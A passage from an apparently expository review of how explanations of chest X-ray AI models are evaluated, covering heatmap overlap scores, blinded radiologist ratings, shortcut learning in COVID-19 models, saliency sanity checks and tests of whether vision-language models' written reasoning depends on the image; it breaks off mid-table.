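The CheXlocalize figures for pneumothorax and lung lesions are very uncertain. Chapagai and colleagues counted only 16 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 10 with a lesion in the dataset's validation and test images combined, so one more hit would change the rate by several percentage points. But the ranking is similar in the larger ChestX-ray14 collection, with enlarged heart far ahead.

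Sharma and colleagues tried to bring a newer vision-language model closer to radiologists. They trained one version on the spoken reasoning in CheXthought and another on both the reasoning and the cursor positions. They then made Grad-CAM heatmaps for 300 new X-rays. The average correlation between the heatmaps and the radiologists' cursor marks was 0.083 for the version without cursor training and −0.004 for the version with it, both close to zero. However, the version trained on cursor positions classified the X-rays more accurately (62.7% against 52.3%). Since this model is also a transformer, Grad-CAM may have been a poor way to show which parts of the image it used.

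Anyone relying on an overlap score also assumes that the heatmap is repeatable, meaning that a second model of the same design, trained on the same data, would produce a similar one. Arun and colleagues also tested repeatability, and Chapagai and colleagues conclude from earlier research that several heatmap methods fail such tests. If a heatmap changes when only the random starting weights change, its overlap with an outline is partly luck. CheXlocalize reduced this problem by averaging heatmaps over many saved versions of its network. Heatmaps from the best single version had a lower IoU than the averaged heatmaps on all ten findings, so a hospital that runs one network could expect worse heatmaps than those in the benchmark.

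### Overlap without looking at the patient

Heatmaps score high for an enlarged heart because the heart is in nearly the same place on every frontal X-ray. A heatmap that always highlighted the lower middle of the chest would match most of the radiologists' outlines, whatever the patient's condition.

Qiu measured how much of a score comes from position alone. Qiu took the box that a heatmap produced for a particular X-ray, kept its size and shape, and either shifted it, placed it at random or fixed it at the centre of the image. For each finding, Qiu took the best-scoring of these placements and checked whether the original box beat it. Researchers who work on ordinary photographs already use such controls, but Qiu found no earlier chest X-ray study that reported one.

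For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position passed on every X-ray, so passing on this finding is no evidence that a heatmap locates anything. Excluding it lowered the average score of class activation mapping, the older method that Grad-CAM generalizes, from 0.490 to 0.417. The two methods beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the seven other findings in ChestX-ray14, and on two of eight in CheXlocalize.

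Three radiologists beat the control on four to seven of the findings, so the test can be passed. But some of their outlines overlapped the reference no better than a well-placed box of the same size, which suggests that overlap is a poor measure for those findings, whoever draws the region.

Without a control like this, an average over many findings can hide which ones the success comes from. Pleural effusion, which collects at the base of the lungs, accounted for 46% of class activation mapping's total advantage over the moved boxes.

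### How closely radiologists agree on location

In CheXlocalize, the three radiologists' highest average IoU was 0.720, well short of 1, for an enlarged heart, which has a clearer border than most diseases. Their hit rate was above 0.9 for four findings, including pneumothorax. Radiologists evidently agree more on where a pneumothorax is than on where its borders lie. The CheXlocalize paper therefore recommends reporting both measures, since a strict test of borders can penalize a heatmap for differences that also occur between radiologists.

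In CheXthought, Sharma and colleagues compared pairs of radiologists' cursor traces of the same X-ray and found a mean IoU of 0.60 over 56,248 pairs. This isn't necessarily the score that a good heatmap should reach, because cursor traces, unlike lesion outlines, include the places that a radiologist checked and found normal.

The median overlap between radiologists' traces was 0.604 on X-rays with a pneumothorax and 0.619 on those with no finding, where there was no lesion to agree about. Much of the overlap must therefore come from radiologists going over the same anatomy. Even a perfect heatmap for a single finding could not match such a trace. If a radiologist's trace filled ten zones of the chest and the disease filled one of them, a heatmap covering exactly that zone would have an IoU of 0.10 with the trace.

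Gaze recordings present the same difficulty. *A Comparison of Object Detection and Phrase Grounding Models* (2025) used the REFLACX recordings to score boxes predicted by models. In one example, the predicted box lay inside the area the radiologist had looked at, so it scored a perfect 1 on the study's measure of explainability, but its IoU with the box around the abnormality was about 0.27. Researchers need to compare a heatmap with the same kind of mark they used to measure agreement between radiologists.

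### What overlap cannot score

Overlap works best for a compact abnormality with a visible edge. Pulmonary edema can spread through both lungs, and any border around it is partly arbitrary. A heatmap might count as a hit even if its hottest point is almost anywhere in the lungs. CheXlocalize leaves out pneumonia on the grounds that doctors diagnose it from more than the image.

An X-ray without disease has nothing to outline, and 36.3% of the traces in CheXthought mention that there was no finding. If researchers score only diseases that are present, the score also leaves out false alarms. For example, the skin folds that the program in Tokyo highlighted as pneumothorax would have no outline to compare with, so they would not lower its average IoU.

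A sign on an X-ray can also be the absence of something normal. Beyond the pleural line of a collapsed lung, the fine markings of normal lung tissue are missing. A radiologist can outline the dark area, but the outline doesn't show that they drew it because the markings were missing.

Radiologists also compare an X-ray with earlier images, and an outline on a single image can't record that comparison. Sharma and colleagues found references to change or stability over time in 84.1% of their reasoning traces. A pneumothorax that has doubled in size since yesterday may have the same outline today as one that has shrunk by half. A heatmap on today's X-ray would then get the same score for both, even though they call for different decisions.

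Overlap also cannot show why a region mattered to the model. A heatmap over the top of the right lung gets the same IoU whether the network responded to the pleural line or to the tip of a chest tube in the same area. Only tests of the model itself can distinguish these cases.

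## Asking radiologists to rate explanations

In a rating study, researchers ask radiologists to score a set of explanations, which can be text or heatmaps. Radiologists can judge qualities that overlap doesn't measure, such as whether the signs in a written explanation support its diagnosis or whether it leaves out a second abnormality. Ratings also allow for differences in expert reasoning, because two explanations of the same X-ray can use different reasoning and both get the top score.

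### How a rating study works

Babakov (2025) points out that medicine has no generally established practice for evaluating explanations. *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI* proposes forming a hypothesis, building and running an online study, then analysing and interpreting the answers. Researchers still have to choose the questions, the scale, the comparison and the order in which raters see the explanations.

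Some questions are about whether the explanation is correct, covers every finding and puts each one in the right place, which a radiologist can check against the X-ray. Others are about how the radiologist responds to the explanation, such as whether they find it clear, useful or a reason to trust the model. None of these questions tests faithfulness, which a radiologist can't judge by looking at the explanation.

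Experts' judgment of an explanation can depend on what they are asked. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) turned the output of counterfactual methods and LIME into short written arguments. LIME alters parts of an input and records how the model's answer changes. Medical experts rated the arguments for plausibility, comprehensibility, completeness and applicability. They gave moderately good ratings overall but were reluctant to use the arguments to explain a decision to a colleague. They found the arguments not specific enough to the case and had no information about how reliable the AI was.

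Most studies use a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging the scores treats every step as equal, although a drop from 5 to 4 may reflect a quibble about wording and a drop from 2 to 1 a dangerous error. Researchers can partly avoid this problem with a test based on ranks, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each X-ray, they subtract one explanation's score from the other's. They then rank the differences by size and check whether the ranks favouring one explanation add up to much more than those favouring the other.

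Radiologists may rate an explanation more harshly or more leniently if they know it came from a machine, so researchers hide the source and shuffle the order. Shuffling also spreads the effects of fatigue, and of seeing a mediocre explanation right after a terrible one, more evenly across the explanations.

Researchers need to check whether the raters agree, but kappa can mislead here because scores for good explanations bunch at the top of the scale. Suppose two radiologists each rate 100 explanations, giving 90 of them a 5 and the other 10 a 4. Both give a 5 to the same 82 explanations and a 4 to the same 2, so they agree on 84%. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.11, even though the two ratings never differ by more than a point.

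Gwet's AC2 is an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently. In its simplest form, with no credit for near misses, the estimate is

*P*ₑ = (1/(*q* − 1)) Σₖ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

where *q* is the number of points on the scale and πₖ is the share of all ratings at point *k*. In the example, *P*ₑ is (0.09 + 0.09)/4, or 0.045, and the coefficient is (0.84 − 0.045)/(1 − 0.045), or 0.83. The full version also gives partial credit when two scores are close.

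Published studies often omit details readers need to judge these choices. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*, a survey of studies in which medical practitioners evaluated explanations, found that reports often left out the interface, the location and participants' pay. Few studies tested their results for statistical significance, which led to overly optimistic conclusions.

### Human and model reasoning, rated blind

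Sharma and colleagues used most of these safeguards to compare human reasoning from CheXthought with reasoning by three AI models. They chose X-rays from 300 patients, half normal and half with disease. They gave the same images to GPT 5.2, MedGemma 1.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and asked each model to reason under the headings the human participants had used.

Three attending-level radiologists who had not contributed to the dataset then scored all 1,200 accounts from 1 to 5. The researchers removed identifying information, randomized the order and reshuffled the labels for every case, so no rater could learn that a particular label always meant a human. The radiologists scored four qualities:

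- **Comprehensiveness of findings.** An account scores low if it reports no pleural effusion when the X-ray shows an obvious one.
- **Causal support.** The evidence should lead to the conclusion. Sharp angles at the base of the lungs support "no effusion", but an account that goes from "no effusion" to "suspected effusion" contradicts itself.
- **Factuality.** Mentioning a central venous catheter that isn't there earns a low score.
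- **Spatial localization.** So does placing an opacity in the right lung when it is in the left.

| Mean score (1–5) | Human | GPT 5.2 | MedGemma 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.03 |
| Causal support | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Factuality | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Spatial localization | 4.88 | 3.79 | 4.34 | 3.50 |
| Overall | 4.81 | 4.14 | 4.13 | 3.89 |

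The human accounts scored significantly higher than every model's on every quality. Overall, the widest gaps were in factuality and location. MedGemma was better than the other two models at locating findings, and its largest gap was instead in causal support.

The averages don't show that two of the models did worse on location when the X-ray showed disease, which matters for diagnosis. GPT 5.2 scored 4.20 for location on normal X-rays but 3.42 on those with disease, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.07 to 2.96. A normal X-ray has no lesion to put in the wrong place, so the normal half of the sample raised both models' averages. MedGemma scored higher on X-rays with disease (4.62) than on normal ones (4.03).

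The comparison was probably unequal. The human participants could consult the original report and often the patient's history, whereas the models received only the images. This extra information may explain some of the human lead, especially in factuality. The blinding may also have been incomplete, since the human accounts began as speech and a radiologist might recognise the style of dictation.

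Sharma and colleagues describe agreement among the three raters as high, with AC2 between 0.69 and 0.96. But the share of scores that matched or differed by only one point ranged from 45% to 98%. At the low end, the raters were at least two points apart more than half the time, which is a lot on a five-point scale. The confidence intervals are narrow, about 0.05 either side of the mean for the models' overall scores, because each mean averages hundreds of ratings. They don't measure how much the scores would change with three different radiologists.

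The human accounts also scored so close to the maximum that the scale left little room for a better score. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since Sharma and colleagues ran their tests, so the size of the gap may be different today.

### Heatmaps without a comparison

Many ratings of heatmaps come from much weaker study designs. In *PulmoX-Net*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort chest X-rays into nine categories and had clinicians review 100 of its Grad-CAM heatmaps. The clinicians gave the heatmaps a mean score of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility. They judged that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest and 95% corresponded at least partly to the expected region of abnormality.

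All 100 heatmaps the clinicians reviewed came from images that the network had classified correctly. Its accuracy was 89.23% on 1,347 test images, so it got about 145 wrong. A doctor who uses such a program doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, so a heatmap would be most valuable if it looked less convincing when the answer was wrong. A review that mixed correct and incorrect answers could have tested this. If heatmaps for both were rated 4.39, they wouldn't help a doctor spot errors.

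The criteria were also lenient. Lungs and chest fill most of a chest X-ray, so almost any heatmap would cover part of them. The percentages imply that at least two heatmaps matched the expected abnormality without focusing on the chest, which suggests that the reviewers had no precise definition. For this part of the work, the study reports no blinding, no second type of explanation for comparison and no measure of agreement between reviewers.

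The study's most useful result is that in 9% of the heatmaps, the clinicians saw attention that seemed to come from an artifact in the image. The network's answers were correct in these cases, but it may have reached them for the wrong reason. Readers could not detect this from the average plausibility score of 4.39 alone.

Adding a second method at least shows whether raters can tell explanations apart. Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* that Grad-CAM did better than LIME on coherency and trust. Participants still had doubts about Grad-CAM's clinical usability, so the preferred method was not necessarily good enough to use.

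Adding raters makes an average rating more precise without changing what the question measures. Karagoz, van Kollenburg and colleagues (2024) surveyed 97 clinicians from several specialties about explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review that includes the survey, reports high ratings for understandability and trust. The review is inconsistent about which explanations the clinicians rated. Its text names Grad-CAM, but its list of methods puts the survey under LIME and SHAP, which divides a model's score among the parts of the input. The study was only a survey, so it can't establish whether the explanations would have changed anyone's diagnosis.

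### What radiologists say they want

Researchers can also ask radiologists what an explanation should contain before building one. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked 26 radiologists and 20 residents at one university's hospitals 30 questions. Most respondents worked mainly with CT and MRI.

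Both groups wanted the model to base its answer on relevant features of the image (86% of senior radiologists and 70% of residents) and to show heatmaps (79% and 65%). But while 86% of senior radiologists wanted the model to use standardized terminology and scoring systems, such as the one for grading findings on mammograms, none of the residents did. The senior group had only about 14 people, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that wide. The survey doesn't establish the reason for it.

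The answers about trust were less consistent. Of the 46 participants, 42 called explainability a precondition for trusting a model, yet most also said that a model without explanations could enter their workflow if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. Biased training data was a major concern for 86% of the senior radiologists, but only half of them thought that an explainable model would be better at revealing such bias.

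Participants in that survey answered in general terms, and about half had no significant experience with machine learning. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used chest X-ray programs every day for about four years, along with 10 AI experts. These radiologists valued heatmaps and confidence levels most, and their other requests were practical:

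- a heatmap they can switch on and off, so that they can form their own impression first
- a label on each highlighted region to show which finding it belongs to
- a reason for the finding, such as whether a nodule looks calcified
- information about which findings the program handles well or badly
- a quick way to report recurring false alarms, such as nipple shadows and ECG leads
- a warning, or no output at all, for findings such as tuberculosis that depend on the patient's history

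Several radiologists said they read the X-ray, reach a preliminary diagnosis, look at the program's output and then return to the image wherever the output differs from their reading. One compared this to playing spot-the-difference. Used this way, a heatmap mainly prompts radiologists to look again at a particular place, so they may rate it highly even if it reveals little about how the model reached its answer.

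The AI experts suggested adding a short radiology report. The radiologists also wanted reasons, but they warned against crowding the screen or showing too much text. One AI expert added that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place. The participants didn't look at a shared example during the interviews, so they may have had quite different displays in mind.

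Radiologists' stated preferences are a useful guide to design, but they can't show which explanation will help. Counterfactuals were the least popular option in the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, chosen by 33% of respondents. But Ud Din and colleagues concluded that example-based explanations, including counterfactuals, gave the most consistently positive results. Their strongest evidence was the *GANterfactual* experiment, which doesn't prove the radiologists wrong because nearly all its participants were lay people.

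### Do good ratings predict better decisions?

The broadest evidence comes from a review by Ud Din and colleagues, who searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. X-rays were the most common type of image, used in 20 studies, and 37 studies used heatmaps or similar methods that score parts of the input. The median study had only 10 clinicians.

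The reviewers assessed each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist, then adjusted the result for the number of raters. They counted any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk and rated only eight studies as low risk. They admit that their size thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but small samples are clearly common. Of the 51 studies, 21 collected opinions or expert checks of the explanations without measuring what clinicians did with them.

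The table covers only studies that measured an outcome explicitly, for instance with a rating scale or a diagnostic test.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
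| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ratings and decisions seem to improve together here, since trust rose in 73% of the studies that measured it and decisions improved in 68%. But the figure for decisions combines the effects of the explanations and the AI's answers. For example, the reviewers count as positive a rise in neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5%, although the AI's answer alone had already raised it to 87.7%. The reviewers also judged the direction of each effect themselves, and a simple count gives a study of six clinicians the same weight as one of 45.

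The low-risk studies show a clearer split. Four, including *GANterfactual* and the survey of 97 clinicians, reported favourable opinions of at least one type of explanation. Three others compared diagnoses, and none found that explanations improved them. Adding heatmaps did not significantly improve the neurosurgeons' diagnoses, emergency doctors did not change their decisions, and clinicians diagnosing breast cancer did worse as explanations became more detailed.

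The remaining low-risk study tested whether 27 ophthalmologists understood six types of AI output, and found that they often overestimated their understanding. A question with a right answer, such as what the highlighted region means, is therefore a better test of understanding than "Did you understand this explanation?"

Ratings may still be useful, because the studies with good ratings and those with disappointing diagnoses mostly tested different explanations on different people. In three small studies of prostate MRI, ratings and performance agreed. Radiologists gave heatmap-type explanations poor ratings in one study, and a companion study found no improvement in detecting lesions. In the third, interactive explanations based on clinical concepts received good ratings and improved the accuracy of scoring. Poor ratings may therefore be a good reason to redesign an explanation before testing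 it further. If the ratings are good, a reading experiment is worth running, and is still needed to find out whether the explanation improves diagnosis.

Trust is the hardest rating to interpret. The review counts an increase as positive, but more trust benefits the patient only when the AI is right. Most of Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong's interviewees thought doctors were more likely to trust AI too little than too much, but the few safety experiments also give reason to worry about over-reliance. In one, 10 clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had made it wrong in some cases.

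Only two of the six studies that explicitly measured safety found an improvement. Both came from the same research group, and they tested 10 and 16 clinicians. Instead of the usual heatmap, they gave clinicians something to compare. One showed arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. In the study with mixed results, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in the AI's predictions, both correct and incorrect.

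## What agreement with radiologists shows about the model

Overlap scores and ratings measure how closely an explanation agrees with radiologists. How strongly that agreement suggests that the model reasons as they do depends on how often the explanation would have agreed equally well if the model had relied on something else. For example, a heatmap that covers the pleural line is weak evidence that the model found the pneumothorax as a radiologist would if models that rely on other features often produce similar heatmaps.

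### Four possible cases

Suppose a model correctly reports a pneumothorax, and a researcher compares its explanation with a radiologist's. The model relied either on signs of the disease or on a shortcut, such as a chest tube, and its explanation either matches the radiologist's or does not.

| | Model relied on the disease | Model relied on a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation matches** | A sound model with a convincing explanation | The explanation hides the shortcut |
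| **Explanation does not match** | The explanation method failed, or the model used a real sign that radiologists do not use | The explanation may have exposed the shortcut |

The researcher can see whether the explanation matches, which gives the row. The column is what they want to know.

A model's explanation can match a radiologist's even when the model relies on a shortcut. A coarse heatmap centred on a chest tube may also cover the pleural line. Some heatmap methods highlight sharp edges whatever the model has learned. A program that writes explanations may have learned only to sound human, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. According to *WeNLEX*, training on human explanations also assumes that the classifier reasons as people do. That assumption fails when the classifier is wrong. If it mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax, no radiologist's explanation can justify the answer, and the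 program may describe a pleural line that isn't there.

A mismatch is just as ambiguous. The explanation method may have misrepresented a sound model, or the model may have relied on a shortcut or on a real cue that radiologists don't use. In an announcement from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the researcher Alex DeGrave gave the example of a model that uses signs of old age in an X-ray to predict that COVID-19 is more likely. The link with age is real, but a doctor would expect the prediction to be based on signs in the lungs.

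A model might pick up a real sign of disease that radiologists haven't learned to look for. Comparing the model's explanations with radiologists' reasoning can't distinguish such a sign from a shortcut, since both count as disagreement. Researchers would have to check whether the cue is still associated with the disease in other hospitals and in patients who have not yet been treated.

### How much a match should count

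Bayes' theorem puts numbers on the inference. Suppose a researcher is 70% confident that a model relies on the disease (*D*). Suppose also that the explanation matches the radiologist's (*M*) in 90% of cases if the model relies on the disease, and in 60% if it relies on a shortcut. All these numbers are invented. After seeing a match, the researcher's confidence should be

P(*D* | *M*) = (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.81 ≈ 0.78

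Among 100 such models, 63 of the 70 that rely on the disease would produce a match, as would 18 of the 30 that rely on a shortcut. Since 63 of those 81 matches come from models that rely on the disease, a match raises the researcher's confidence by only eight percentage points, from 70% to 78%.

Now suppose the researcher chooses X-rays on which the disease and the shortcut lie far apart. One patient might have an untreated pneumothorax on the left and a tube draining fluid on the right. If a model relies on tubes, a faithful heatmap would highlight the tube rather than the pneumothorax. If the match rate among the 30 unsound models falls to 10%, only 3 of them produce a match, and confidence that a matching model is sound rises to 63/66, or about 95%.

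| | Ordinary X-rays | Disease and shortcut far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Matches if the model relies on the disease | 90% | 90% |
| Matches if it relies on a shortcut | 60% | 10% |
| Confidence after a match | 78% | 95% |
| Confidence after a mismatch | 37% | 21% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two match rates, which is 1.5 for the ordinary X-rays and 9 for the chosen ones. If the ratio is 1, even an impressive match leaves confidence at 70%. Better-looking explanations would hardly help, because even if every sound model produced a match on the ordinary X-rays, a match would raise confidence only to 80%.

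Testing more X-rays helps if each provides independent evidence. Five independent matches on ordinary X-rays would also bring confidence to about 95%, but the matches are unlikely to be independent. If tubes usually lie beside the trapped air, a model that relies on tubes will repeatedly produce matches for that same reason.

How confident a researcher should be after a match also depends on how confident they were before it. Someone who was 20% confident before a match on an ordinary X-ray should be about 27% confident after it.

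### Shortcuts in COVID-19 models

A starting confidence of 70% would have been too high for many of the models that researchers built in 2020 to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many of these models learned from X-rays of COVID-19 patients in one collection and X-rays of other people in another. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, therefore predicted the diagnosis.

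DeGrave and his colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 in the same way. They used 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from the NIH collection. The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain, and simpler models did no better.

Some of the heatmaps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but many also highlighted the side markers, arrows drawn on the image, its edges or the diaphragm. A researcher who checked only a few could easily have found the explanations reassuring. Joseph Janizek says in the Allen School announcement that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many.

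DeGrave and colleagues then tested what the heatmaps had suggested. They swapped the side markers between X-rays with and without COVID-19. Giving an image a marker typical of the COVID-19 collection raised the models' estimated odds of the disease. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the estimated odds, apparently because patients in the two collections had been positioned differently.

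Good performance at a new hospital does not rule out shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both sets of images. If one of these is correlated with the disease at both hospitals, a model can rely on it and still do well on the external test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

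Chest drains are the most obvious shortcut for detecting pneumothorax, and researchers can exclude images that show them from the test. The test then covers only patients without a drain, who most need a prompt warning. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two large public collections after this exclusion. This is consistent with the gap that Rueckel and colleagues found between patients with and without tubes.

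### Heatmaps that ignore the model

A match counts for nothing if the heatmap would have looked the same whatever the model had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for this:

- **Randomise the weights.** Arun and colleagues later used this test on X-rays. The heatmap should change.
- **Randomise the labels.** Shuffle the labels in the training data and train a second network until it has memorised them. This network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of the properly trained one.

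Grad-CAM and a plain map of the gradients passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed. This method traces gradients back to single pixels and discards negative values on the way. Its heatmaps hardly changed when the researchers destroyed what the network had learned. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

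The comparison with edges matters for pneumothorax because a pleural line is an edge. A method of this kind could highlight the line even if the network had learned nothing about collapsed lungs, and a radiologist might approve of the result. This is why Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging explanations by eye. With some other methods, the outline of a bird in a photograph stayed visible after they randomised several blocks of the network, even though the underlying numbers had changed a great deal.

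In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounded these experiments, and that some of the failures may be due more to the tasks than to the heatmap methods. One original task was to recognise a handwritten digit on a blank background. Almost any method has to highlight the digit because the image contains nothing else, so two similar heatmaps are weak evidence that a method ignores the model.

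Passing the checks shows only that a heatmap depends on the model's weights. The heatmap may still mark evidence the model didn't use. It is still an open question whether Grad-CAM marks the evidence a model used.

### Testing heatmaps against known evidence

To answer that question, researchers need cases in which they already know part of the model's evidence. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built a benchmark of such cases, called MedGround-Bench. They took three public collections in which experts had drawn boxes around findings, and turned each finding into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image shows evidence of a pneumothorax. They put these questions to six vision-language models and filtered each model's answers in three steps:

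1. **Keep the correct answers.** If a model answers a question wrongly, discard the question for that model.
2. **Edit the finding out.** RadEdit, a program that alters X-rays, repaints the area inside the expert's box as if the finding were absent. Keep the question only if the model's answer flips.
3. **Edit the background.** RadEdit repaints everything outside the box instead. Keep the question only if the answer stays the same.

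The flip indicates that the model needed something inside the box. The background edit is a check on whether the model was just reacting to any change in the image. For the remaining questions, a faithful heatmap should mark the box.

Only 1,880 of the six models' roughly 37,000 direct answers passed all three steps. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, 2,060 passed. A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how often its answers passed. On the ImaGenome collection, Gemma3-4B answered 84.7% of the questions correctly, but only 3.0% passed. MedGemma-4B, a related model with medical training, answered just 57.9% correctly, yet 19.9% passed.

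The models didn't necessarily use shortcuts in all the other cases. Every question is about a finding that is present, so a model that always answered "yes" would be right every time and never flip. RadEdit may also leave traces of the disease, and some evidence extends beyond the box. For example, whether a heart is enlarged depends on its width relative to the chest.

Xiong and colleagues then used the surviving questions to test 11 existing explanation methods and one of their own, MedFocus. It works as follows:

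1. Locate 11 anatomical regions, such as the heart and each lung, by matching the X-ray to a normal one on which the regions are already marked.
2. Black out one region at a time, and also some combinations, such as both lungs.
3. Measure how much less probable the model's original answer becomes. For each word or word fragment *yₜ* in the answer, take the drop in log-probability, count any increase as zero and add up the results: Δ = Σₜ max(0, log *p*(*yₜ* | original image) − log *p*(*yₜ* | blacked-out image)).
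4. Report the region with the largest Δ. If no region makes the answer more than about a quarter less probable, report the whole image.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and blacking out the right lung lowers it to 0.2. Δ is then log 4, or about 1.39. If blacking out the heart lowers the probability only to 0.7, Δ is about 0.13, so MedFocus reports the right lung.

The table gives the average IoU between each method's regions and the experts' boxes for direct answers.

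| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.345 | 0.085 | 0.203 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.392 | 0.077 | 0.227 |
| Occlusion | 0.222 | 0.136 | 0.206 |
| MedFocus | 0.543 | 0.149 | 0.330 |

Grad-CAM scored poorly even though the models demonstrably depended on the marked region. On two collections, it scored lower than gradient-weighted attention, which did well by highlighting so much of the image that it completely covered almost every box. A mismatch between Grad-CAM and radiologists is therefore weak evidence against models like these.

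MedFocus had the highest IoU on all three collections, though it barely beat occlusion on VinDr-CXR. Part of its lead may come from working like the benchmark, since both alter a region and check how the answer changes. It also takes its anatomical regions from ImaGenome, the collection where it did best. The choice of threshold does not explain the lead. Xiong and colleagues tuned it for three of the other methods, and the best of them reached an average IoU of 0.264, against 0.379 for MedFocus.

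All six models were small and open, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. The selection of cases is a more basic limit. MedGround-Bench contains only answers that depended on the marked region, so it can help estimate how often an explanation matches when the model is sound (the invented 90% in the example above). It can't be used to estimate the match rate for models that rely on a shortcut, which matters just as much. Even a verified region may contain a shortcut. If a chest tube runs through the box, RadEdit may remove the tube along with the pneumothorax, and the answer could change because the tube is gone.

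### Testing written reasoning

A chain of thought is supposed to lead from the image to the answer. Researchers can therefore test whether its text depends on the image and whether the answer depends on that text.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the text from four models depended on the image. Two were versions of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking that they had trained on CheXthought, one with cursor positions and one without. The other two were the original Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and MedGemma 1.5. They asked each model to interpret a chest X-ray and explain its reasoning, without supplying an image. All four described findings every time. They did not run this test on GPT 5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, the other two models in their blind ratings.

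The result proves that a model can write radiological reasoning without an X-ray, but not that it ignores an X-ray when it has one. A refusal to answer would not have settled whether the model uses X-rays either. As *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, a model may refuse because it needs the evidence or because it has a fixed habit of refusing, and only its refusal rate on real images can distinguish the two.

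Hiding part of a real image is more informative. Sharma and colleagues blacked out the region that mattered for each diagnosis and counted how often the model still reported the finding.

| Still reported after masking (%) | Trained on reasoning and cursor | Trained on reasoning only | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0 | 0 | 41.6 | 75.0 |
| Pleural effusion | 20 | 10 | 75.0 | 0 |
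| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 2.6 | 71.4 |
| All findings | 4 | 6 | 19.6 | 47.4 |

The figures for single findings probably rest on few X-rays (71.4% is five out of seven), so the overall rates are more reliable. A black rectangle doesn't resemble anything in a normal X-ray, and it might make a model less likely to report any finding. But that can't explain why MedGemma still reported almost half the findings when the relevant region was covered.

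In the blind ratings, MedGemma received the best scores of the three AI models for locating findings. Radiologists evidently can't tell from an accurately located description whether the model depended on that region to produce it. By contrast, the Grad-CAM heatmaps of the model trained on cursor positions had almost no correlation with radiologists' marks, yet that model never reported a pneumothorax once the region was hidden. Judging the models only by their agreement with radiologists would have overrated MedGemma and underrated the other model.

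Sharma and colleagues also tested how models compare X-rays taken over time, by showing them a patient's images in the correct order, reversed or shuffled. MedGemma described the change correctly in 59% of cases with the correct order and 24% with the reversed order. For the model trained on reasoning and cursor positions, the corresponding figures were 95% and 87%. MedGemma may have relied partly on the usual course of a disease, which would produce a believable account of improvement or decline without actually comparing the images.

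Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested the link between models' written reasoning and their answers by editing the reasoning. They asked two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, questions about scans of the head, chest and abdomen. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the side, size or presence of a finding. If the reasoning mentioned a pneumothorax and the edit ruled it out, the answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" should change from "yes" to "no".

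The edited text was returned to the model as evidence in the prompt and, separately, as if the model had just written it. The table shows how often the answer changed to the one the edit implied.

| Answer followed the edit (%) | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as evidence | 33.3 | 55.9 |
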